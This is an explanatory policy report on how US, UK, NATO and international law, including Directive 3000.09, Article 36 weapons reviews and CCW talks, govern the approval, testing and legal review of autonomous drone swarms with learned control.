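The directive does not rule out a decentralised swarm with learned control. It sets no numerical threshold, so officials could approve such a swarm on strong or weak evidence. They must also decide whether the swarm allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The level of judgement can vary with the situation.

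### Two approvals, with exemptions

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Fielding means operational use, including the use of a prototype in an operation, but not tests or experiments.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
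| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown it, with the actual controls and training |
| Failures | The design addresses them | Protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in conditions and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct faults quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

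Formal development usually starts after engineers have settled the preliminary design. The neural network that will fly the drones may not exist at that point, so reviewers at the first review can examine the swarm's safety filter, weapon lock and test plan but can find out little about the learned controller. Most of the evidence about the controller arrives at the second review, when the department has already spent much of the money.

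Four kinds of weapon are exempt from both approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers

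A supervised swarm that shoots down drones approaching an air base would not need senior review, but a swarm that searches for enemy vehicles on its own would. Both would need testing, which is required for semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks officials must make for them. It does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a swarm fielded under a waiver should still have been through both. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

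### Retraining and regrouping an approved swarm

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if it differs enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The directive lists five things in which a substantial difference can have this effect: the weapon's algorithms, its planned missions, the places where it is meant to operate, the targets it is meant to attack, and the countermeasures expected from an enemy.

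The table applies the clause to six changes. The last column is an interpretation, because the directive gives no examples and does not define "substantially".

| Change to an approved swarm | Item on the list | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Add fuel trucks to the permitted targets | Target set | Yes, unless the approval already covered them |
| Move from open country to a city | Operational environment | Yes, unless the approval already covered cities |
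| Retrain the recogniser on trucks with dazzle paint | Algorithms, countermeasures | Arguable, since the targets are still trucks |
| Retrain the flight controller with different rewards | Algorithms | Depends on what counts as substantial |
| Merge two approved swarms of 20 into one of 40 | None by name | Possibly not |
| Lose 8 of 20 drones during a mission | None | No, because nobody has modified the weapon |

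The rows on retraining show why "substantially" is hard to apply to a neural network. When Gadipudi and colleagues changed a single training weight, only the larger groups of drones became more dangerous. An official who looked at the size of the change, or repeated the test with three drones, would have called it minor.

The list omits group size, although adding a single drone can break a rule that worked before. Officials could close this gap without rewriting the directive by stating in each approval the range of group sizes it covers. That range should include the smaller groups that remain after losses or when jamming splits the swarm.

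The armed service that owns the weapon submits it for review, so in practice the service makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. It can ask a working group of representatives from across the department for advice, but it doesn't have to.

Changes that don't require senior review may still need testing. The Congressional Research Service interprets the directive as requiring new tests after any change to a system's operating state, including a change due to machine learning. The directive's text is slightly weaker, because the director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for realistic testing, decides what testing takes place. The text is also written for a system whose operating states engineers can list, such as searching, returning and landing, with a table of which state can follow which. Retraining a network could leave the list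 and the table unchanged but make the drones behave very differently within each state.

These rules conflict somewhat with the requirement that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. A quick correction is useful only if the corrected version can return to service before the next fault or enemy countermeasure appears. The rules are even harder to apply to a swarm that learns in flight, since its algorithms change before anyone can submit them for approval.

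### How many reviews there have been

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many were rejected, or how long a review takes. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones might lead to earlier decisions on such weapons, but the public record does not show which approvals followed.

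A fiscal year 2025 law requires the defense secretary to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A very low count of approvals would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few weapons needed a review, that the services had classified their weapons as semi-autonomous, or that officials had granted waivers.

The U.S. Congress can now more easily check whether a waiver has been granted under Directive 3000.09. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon and give the waiver's reason and expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it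 by reissuing the policy under a new number.

This is a useful check, but it comes after the decision, so a swarm could be in combat for almost a month before Congress learned of its waiver. The section also requires no notice when a service decides that a weapon is exempt, which is probably the easier way to avoid a review.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision.

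The deadline was 3 September. No news report up to early December shows that the Pentagon has issued the new version, and its planned changes are not public. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to US policy. A separate law requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so they could learn of a new version before the public does.

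The memorandum contains arguments for both a looser and a stricter directive. It criticises "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders rigorous testing. It does not mention the two-stage senior review.

Its definition of robustness would be demanding for a swarm. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Developers would have to test beyond those conditions, for example by flying more drones than they intend to use, under more jamming than they expect.

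Under the memorandum, no company may have the ability to materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore could not send a retrained controller to a fielded swarm on its own, even if the new version were safer. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

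Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what was being considered for the update. Gallego told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that removing people from decisions to kill would make killing, and therefore war, easier. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in response that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This describes the directive poorly, because "in the loop" usually refers to semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, and the senior review exists for weapons that select targets without an operator.

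Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that the current directive could already adapt to new technology and that the military had its own reasons to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could still help by putting the central role of human judgement into law.

### The defence bills for 2027

The Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would do some of this. NOTUS reported in June that the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define that judgement. It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*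 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would order an update of the directive that covers many of the same issues in less detail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The association judged it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress.

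For swarms, reporting incidents and tests would probably matter more than another reference to "appropriate judgement", a phrase that is already in the directive and would be just as vague in law. Putting the testing rules into law would make a bigger difference, because the Pentagon could no longer remove them by issuing a new directive.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's approach depends less on who selects the target. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules on "dependable" AI, which apply to AI throughout British defence, not only in weapons. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams assess ethical and safety risks from planning onwards. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. British military equipment also needs a safety case, the kind of reasoned argument that the Bristol researchers tried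 to extend to swarms.

JSP 936 would cover a swarm that uses machine learning even if an operator approves every target, because it applies to AI, whereas the American directive would exempt that swarm from senior review. The broader British coverage is an advantage, since operators can approve wrong targets and drones can collide on the way. But the American rule is easier for an outsider to apply, because anyone who knows how a weapon selects targets can make a reasonable guess about whether it needs senior review. The British result depends on how well a project team rates its own risks.

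NATO leaves weapons testing, review and approval to each member country, although in 2021 it adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI, including reliability and governability. This could become a problem if allied swarms operate together. Britain and the United States, for example, might each approve their own drones without anyone testing what happens when the two swarms pass targets to each other.

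### Who is left to do the testing

Under the directive, the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, evaluates results and directs retesting after changes. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and described much of its work as redundant. The cut leaves fewer independent people to judge whether the armed services' tests were realistic, while learned controllers are making that harder to judge. It does not halve the number of tests, because the services run most of them themselves.

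The office that promotes responsible AI in the Pentagon is even smaller. It had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department had 378 uses of AI at that time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress' auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Neither office approves weapons, but the people who do need a source of expertise.

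GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, which covered target recognition and other tools. Six projects had identified risks in operational use, which is expected of any team that looks for them. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. This is more troubling, because an autonomous weapon under senior review cannot be approved without a monitoring plan, and monitoring is the only way to notice that an enemy or a new environment has made old test results irrelevant. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage.

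Recent tests have exposed failures in autonomous boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another struck it and went over its deck. In a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software had stopped responding to commands in a Navy exercise and sat idle in the water. It also reported that some of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed or missed their targets in Ukraine.

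The exercise in which a dozen boats went idle is the most relevant to swarms, because their failing together suggests a shared cause. Stopping was a built-in safety response, but a boat stopped in a shipping lane is itself a hazard. These incidents can't establish a failure rate because the number of successful trials is missing. They also happened in tests and exercises, which are the right place for such faults to appear.

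### Whether review is too slow

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that committees take months or years while the enemy keeps improving. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from AI that does not do quite what people intend. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July he ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. The November memo on the new Autonomous Warfare Command continues in this direction. The milestones that Vincent lists concern the commander, careers in robotics and authority to buy equipment, not testing.

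Full testing can be too slow to keep up with an enemy's changes. Suppose it takes 300 missions without a failure to support a 1% limit on failures, and a test range can run ten missions a day. The tests take a month. If the enemy changes its camouflage or jamming every three weeks and the military repeats all the tests after every update, the swarm will always be out of date. Meanwhile, soldiers without the swarm may have to do the same job at greater risk and with less accurate weapons.

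But it's not clear that the senior review causes much of the delay. Hegseth's complaints often concern weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who rejected "slow-moving bureaucracy", and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons. Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them, so their delays must come from elsewhere. The Pentagon hasn't published how long the review takes for weapons that do need it, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an emergency.

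GAO's broader work on weapons suggests a different cause of delays. Programmes told GAO that problems discovered in testing contributed to delays, but skipping the tests would have left those problems in the weapons. GAO recommends involving testers earlier, so that they help shape a design instead of finding its faults at the end. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver weapons on time and within budget, and concluded that requiring mature technology could speed up delivery. Learned control of large swarms is not yet mature, which is a reason to expect delays whether or not the directive changes.

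Caution therefore justifies the tests more than it justifies the number of signatures. Senior officials could approve a procedure once, covering the safety filter, the permitted group sizes, the retraining method, and a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. Engineers could then update the swarm within those limits without returning to the three officials each time. This would work best for target recognition, because a computer can run a new recogniser on 30,000 stored images overnight. It would save less time for flight control. A simulator can reject a bad controller quickly, but somebody would still have to fly the group, because real robots may behave worse than simulated ones, as they did in the Bristol cloakroom.

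## Legal weapons review of a swarm with learned control

The Pentagon's senior review includes a legal review required by US policy. In most countries, the duty to review new weapons comes from a treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds rules on the conduct of war to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol.

### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state must not field a weapon that would be prohibited in all circumstances, and must restrict the use of one that would be prohibited only in some. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the duty also applies in peacetime and begins as soon as the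 state studies the weapon. A state that buys a swarm cannot rely on a review by the manufacturer or an ally.

Article 36 does not set out a review procedure, and no international body checks the results. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) describes two national systems. In Germany, a defence ministry steering group of legal, technical and operational staff makes recommendations. In Sweden, an independent delegation approves or rejects weapons, although its decisions aren't legally binding. The delegation handled two or three reviews a year at the time.

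Few other states are known to do anything similar. Boulanin counted 174 parties to the protocol and only 12 to 15 with a known review mechanism. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that published the study, put the number at "fewer than 20". Buchan still uses that figure in 2026, but takes it from a 2019 article. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number could be higher. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) reports that fourteen states took part in a forum on the subject in 2015. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a meeting in Geneva ten years after that forum, where government experts described their national practices to one another. Even so, Buchan thinks many parties probably don't meet the obligation.

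The United States is not a party to the protocol, and it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It reviews weapons because its own policy requires it, and began doing so before the protocol existed. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that other commitments, such as the promise not to use unlawful weapons, also imply a duty to assess new ones. Israel is not a party either, but it reviews weapons and calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it fights with lawful means.

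For swarms, the scope of American weapons reviews matters more than their legal basis. According to Buchan, the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means or methods of warfare more generally.

### The questions a reviewer asks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, published a guide to legal weapons reviews in 2006. Most reviewers ask similar questions, and a swarm makes some of them much harder to answer.

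**Does a specific rule ban the swarm?** No treaty bans drone swarms as such, but a reviewer has to check what the drones carry, since chemical and biological weapons are illegal however they are delivered. An armed drone that by default lands when it loses contact, and then explodes when a person approaches, could also count as an anti-personnel mine, which many states have banned.

Whether a swarm causes unnecessary suffering depends mostly on the warhead. Fifty drones that each carry an ordinary bomb raise much the same question as one. A reviewer may restrict the weapon's use. In Buchan's example, a reviewer approves an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

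**Can its users direct it at a lawful target?** The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which are those that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Learned and decentralised control make this question hard to answer because users set conditions and the swarm's software turns those conditions into attacks.

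A legal review assesses a weapon in its normal or expected use. The state doesn't have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. But jamming and the loss of drones to enemy fire are part of normal use for a military swarm, so a review that considers only the full swarm with working radios has not considered its expected use.

Reviewers disagree about whether to apply the Martens Clause as a further test. The clause, part of the law of war since 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Human Rights Watch says reviewers should recognise that many people find fully autonomous weapons unacceptable under this clause. Buchan reads it as a guide to interpreting other rules, and the United States denies that it prohibits any particular weapon. A reviewer who applies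 the clause as a separate test could reject a swarm that passed every other test.

### One drone, its software or the whole group

A reviewer also has to decide what to review. The options give very different results:

| Object of review | What the review could settle | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | Warhead effects, braking, recognition by a single camera | Everything that depends on the other drones |
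| The software | Coded limits, the recogniser's test results | Behaviour on other aircraft or in larger groups |
| The group at a stated size | Coordination, attack limits, the effect of losses | Other sizes and other mixes of drones |
| Swarming as a way of fighting | Whether the general practice can be lawful | How well a particular swarm performs |

Article 36 covers all of these because it includes any "means or method" of warfare. Buchan considers attacking targets with drone swarms a method of warfare that states must review. Unarmed scouts are covered too if they collect information for targeting, because equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack is a means of warfare.

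For a US legal review to cover the whole swarm, the swarm would have to count as a weapon system. Buchan treats Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, as a single weapon system because it detects a rocket, predicts where it will land and intercepts it in one unbroken chain. Under this sensible test, an unarmed scout, the radio network and the bombers that attack the scout's targets also form one system. But a reviewer could reach a different answer using a 1979 US Army regulation, which limited a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Under that wording, the scout would fall outside the legal review, just as it can fall outside the Pentagon's directive.

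In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja warn against being too legalistic about such definitions. They recommend asking which functions of a system the law regulates and whether the system can perform them lawfully. A swarm is best reviewed as a group of a stated size, because a commander will use it as a group. The reviewer can then add files on the drone and the software as evidence.

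### When a changed swarm becomes a new weapon

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and states give different thresholds for reviewing a modified weapon. The UK government reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. A Belgian officer quoted by the ICRC said that Belgium reviews a weapon again when a modification, such as an added accessory, alters its function. In the US Army, the original legal opinion lapses if soldiers change a weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or anticipated effects. Buchan's test is whether the change is "material".

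Buchan gives the example of a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel as a change that isn't material. This is convincing for a single drone, but in a swarm the neighbours' safety filters may rely on how hard that drone can brake, and a lighter model with weaker motors could make their calculations wrong. A new mix of drones can therefore be a material change to the group even if a reviewer has approved every model in it.

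Retraining is harder to classify. McKee and Colclough describe an exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks so that automated sensors no longer recognised them. The software needed an update, perhaps within hours. The intended target was still a tank and the bomb was unchanged, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that neither the intended use nor the anticipated effects had changed. But as with dazzle paint, the retrained recogniser might also mistake other objects, such as farm trailers, for tanks. McKee and Colclough do not say when retraining should require a new review, but recommend that the Army define this.

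A change to the swarm should require another review if it invalidates a test or proof on which the approval relied, because the reviewer then needs to see new results. Replacing the neural network that flies the drones would invalidate the group flight tests, whereas changing the colour of the operator's display would rarely invalidate any evidence. Cyber weapons raise a similar timing problem because their code also changes. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), looks to reviews of those weapons for guidance on when a learning system needs another review.

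To speed up reviews, McKee and Colclough also propose that lawyers at headquarters review a base system once and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications, or that unit lawyers write preliminary reviews. But Buchan's account suggests that a commander and legal adviser in the field may lack the technical knowledge to assess AI and have no experts to ask. The fixed set of tests suggested earlier for senior review would help here too, since the lawyer would only have to check whether the new version had passed.

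### An error rate the law does not give

The law sets no maximum error rate. Boulanin asks whether a recogniser that identifies the correct target 80% of the time would be good enough, or whether it should be right 100% of the time, and concludes that reviewers can decide only case by case. The answer depends on the type of target, the weapon's effects and the place of use.

Backstrom and Henderson, in a 2012 article that Boulanin quotes, point out that no single pass-or-fail test can establish reliability, because every result has statistical confidence bounds. If a recogniser gets 8 of 10 objects right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is above about 49%. With 800 correct out of 1,000, the measured accuracy is the same, but the lower bound rises to about 78%.

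*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure. A reviewer should assess at least three of a swarm's error rates separately: how often it attacks the wrong kind of object, how often it attacks outside its area or time limit, and how often the group does something nobody planned. A low rate for one doesn't make up for a high rate for another.

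Boulanin's checklist includes the question of whether automation would improve compliance with the law compared with existing weapons. This is a fair test, since an army without the swarm would probably use something else. But the comparison must include the number of attacks. Suppose crews with ordinary drones hit the wrong object in 5% of attacks and make 10 attacks a day, while a swarm errs in 1% and makes 100. On average, the swarm would make one wrong attack a day, twice as many as the crews, despite its lower error rate. This assumes that the swarm's extra attacks don't replace others that would have gone ahead anyway.

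### Who has evidence about the group

The state must carry out the review, but Goussac and Liivoja note that industry may hold much of the performance data. Contracts and trade secrets can prevent companies from sharing it. Boulanin describes one remedy, in which the United States sends a military adviser to the manufacturer to make sure tests meet the agreed standard.

In a swarm, one company may build the aircraft, another the coordination software and a third the recogniser. Access to company data doesn't solve the problem this creates, because each company can provide excellent results for its own part although nobody has tested the parts together. Boulanin recommends testing hardware and software separately and then the whole system, including cases in which some parts fail. For a swarm, the state will usually have to order and pay for those group tests itself. A state that buys the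 drones off the shelf may have neither the money nor a suitable test range.

The reviewer should ask for evidence on the whole swarm early enough for the contract to require it. If the contract requires only data on single drones, the company has no obligation to fly fifty of them together when a lawyer asks two years later.

### Whether existing reviews are enough

Buchan thinks Article 36 can handle military AI without continuous reviews. On this reading, a weapon is "new", and needs a review, when a state adopts it and again when it changes materially. The reviewer can deal with remaining doubts by attaching conditions. In one example, a robot vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but not at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer approves it with a checklist that tells commanders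 which conditions are suitable for its use.

A strong argument for this approach is that armies use artillery although nobody can predict exactly where a given shell will land, because test firings show how widely shells scatter. A reviewer could accept a neural network on the same basis if tests show how often it fails within a fixed operating envelope. Buchan still requires the developers' experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the system to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, and must refuse approval if such limits would not be enough.

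The weak point is that a commander must be able to tell whether the conditions hold. Rain is easy to see, but it is much harder to notice that the vehicles below no longer resemble the training images, or that the swarm has split into two groups of a size nobody tested. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, unlike the physics that govern a shell's flight.

Buchan lists Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2022), who wrote *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns*, among those who favour review throughout a system's life. Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law for the Australian Defence Force, sets out such a process in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Traditional reviews assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully and leave the choice of targets to commanders. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of the targeting,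 so Copeland wants reviewers to examine the software as well.

In a "functional review", the reviewer takes each targeting function in turn and identifies the legal rules that govern it, the required standard of compliance and the places where the weapon will operate. Engineers supply performance data and test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. The reviewer then assesses the legal risk, decides how much human control the function needs, and confirms who is responsible. Monitoring continues once the weapon is in use. Australia added the functional review to its official guide and planned to trial it for 12 to 24 months from early 2024.

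Buchan objects that Article 36 does not require continuous review. Continuous review would also be a lot of work, since a swarm with monthly software updates would change 12 times a year, at least four times the total number of reviews Sweden's delegation was handling in 2015. But Buchan's approach needs monitoring too, because somebody has to notice a material change before a lawyer can review it.

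The two approaches differ most when the enemy changes but the swarm doesn't. For example, dazzle paint could suddenly make a recogniser unreliable, even though the weapon isn't new and its software hasn't changed. Under Buchan's approach, the old approval stands, and the commander has to realise that its conditions no longer hold. Under Copeland's, officials monitoring the weapon should examine its legality again. Copeland's approach is safer for a swarm with learned control, and states can adopt it without settling what the treaty strictly requires. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise see reviews as a way to restrict a weapon wherever it can't comply with the law predictably and reliably.

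Some critics doubt that a review can work at all if the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases its argument on the ban on indiscriminate weapons. If users can't understand, predict or explain how a weapon functions, they cannot control its effects, which potentially makes it indiscriminate by nature. Its example is machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation. The paper also lists swarm technology among the developments that could erode existing legal limits, but it does not claim that every swarm is unlawful.

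The ICRC also says that before activating an autonomous weapon, the commander must judge the lawfulness of every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This is only possible if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. It is especially difficult for swarms. With a decentralised swarm, the commander would also have to consider what the drones might do after some are lost or a communication link breaks.

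SIPRI's 2015 study supports part of this criticism, since Boulanin found no reliable method for testing the most complex autonomous systems. Newer research on learned swarm controllers has produced better filters and some narrow proofs, but still no general method.

The ICRC's argument is convincing for unpredictable target selection and for learning after launch, but less convincing as a reason to reject a swarm only because nobody can explain its flight paths. Even if nobody can predict which drone will fly left around a hill, the reviewer can still put a limit on the harm when separate hardware keeps all the drones inside the area and locks their weapons. But keeping the drones inside the area does little to protect a farmer there if nobody can predict which objects the swarm will attack.

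### A review file for an imaginary swarm

Suppose a state wants to approve a swarm with the following limits:

- **Size:** 9 to 12 identical quadcopters. A drone that can't reach at least eight others locks its weapon and flies home.
- **Software:** a learned flight controller and a separate learned recogniser, both frozen. The drones can't arm with any other version.
- **Flight:** a safety filter on separate hardware enforces the boundary and the distance between drones.
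- **Target:** one model of military radar vehicle, with at most four attacks per mission.
- **Place:** open country where the commander has good reason to expect no civilians and no more than 50 other vehicles or similar objects.
- **Recall:** the weapon lock closes if no fresh permission arrives for 10 seconds.

The minimum group size matters as much as the maximum. If each size requires 300 missions without a failure, testers need 1,200 missions to cover groups of 9 to 12 drones. Without a minimum, they would need 3,600 to cover every size from 1 to 12.

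| Question | Evidence in the file | Could it support approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specific rule ban it? | Design documents, the state's treaties | Yes |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | An earlier review of the same bomb | Yes, for use against vehicles |
| Does it stay in its area? | Braking proof, measured position errors | Yes, unless spoofing exceeds the assumed error |
| Do the drones keep apart? | Filter proof, braking tests with worn and damaged drones | Yes, within the tested limits |
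| Does the group behave as planned? | 1,200 missions with losses and jamming, no failures | Yes, if a failure rate just under 1% at each size is acceptable |
| Does it attack only the radar vehicle? | 30,000 other objects, no wrong nominations | Yes, if about one wrong nomination in 200 missions is acceptable |
| Can the commander stop it? | Tests of the weapon lock | Yes, within about 12 seconds if messages take up to 2 |
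| Is each attack proportionate? | None | No, so the commander has to judge this before launch |
| Why do the networks act as they do? | Very little | No |

The 30,000 trials without an error support an error rate below 0.01%, which at 50 objects per mission gives the figure of one in 200. This assumes that the test objects resemble those in the area and that the swarm inspects each object once. Some of these errors would be strikes on other military vehicles, which would violate the order but not necessarily the law.

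A reviewer could defend a restricted approval on this evidence. But one who agrees with the ICRC that users must be able to explain how a weapon works might refuse, because the networks can't be explained from the file. If the reviewer accepts statistical evidence, the decision depends heavily on the restrictions.

**Retraining the flight controller** invalidates the results of the 1,200 group missions, which would take four months to repeat at ten a day. The filter proof still holds, and so do the recogniser's results, because the recogniser is a separate network. If the controller keeps learning during flight, there is no fixed version to test, and the answer on group behaviour changes to "no".

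Raising the maximum to 40 drones would add 28 swarm sizes, and testing each one 300 times would take 8,400 missions, or more than two years. If testers tried only a few sizes, they would need further analysis to show that the others behave similarly, because the formation rule that worked for ten flying robots failed with eleven.

A developer that removes the safety filter might argue that the controller has learned not to cross the boundary, since it never did so in 1,200 test missions. That record supports a breach rate below 0.25%, or one mission in 400, and only in conditions like those of the tests. After this change, an approval might still hold for use in the middle of a desert, but not a kilometre from a neutral country's border.

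The review becomes harder if the swarm's targets also include trucks. The radar vehicle is a military objective by nature, but a truck may be one only because of how soldiers use it, and the ICRC considers such cases poorly suited to general target profiles. Better recognition would not settle whether a truck is a military objective, as with the white vans in Ukraine. Human targets are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection at once.

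If the swarm operated in a town, with 5,000 other objects instead of 50, the same recogniser could make one wrong nomination every two missions. The empty line on proportionality would also become a much bigger problem. In open country without civilians, the commander could judge proportionality before launch with some confidence. In a town, the commander would have to judge it in advance for every street where a radar vehicle might park, without knowing who would be there when the bomb fell.

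## Arms-control proposals that would limit swarms

Each state conducts its own military approvals and legal reviews of swarms, usually in secret. An arms-control agreement would set common limits, and states have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties and restricts each type of weapon through a separate protocol, which binds only the states that join it.

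### The decision of 21 November 2026

At a CCW conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed, as a compromise, to give a group of government experts two years to write an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

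According to a Japanese report on the final document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts will examine how existing law applies to these weapons, what would help states follow it, and whether the law needs developing. Their first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027. In 2028 they will report and recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the group only had to produce "elements" of an instrument, so the new mandate is some progress. But the group works by consensus, so any one state can block both the text and the recommendation.

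The decision falls between two proposals that states had submitted earlier that month:

| | Instrument | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted decision | Not decided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is fair for swarms, because a size limit that seems strict today may look arbitrary in five years. However, a binding treaty can put its numerical limits in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

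Russia was more hostile. At a preparatory meeting in September, it said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. During the conference, Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, Reuters reported in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

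China's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. But in a 2018 paper for the expert group, China described the weapons of concern as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Any swarm with a working recall order would fall outside that description, so China could accept a ban on such weapons while giving up little.

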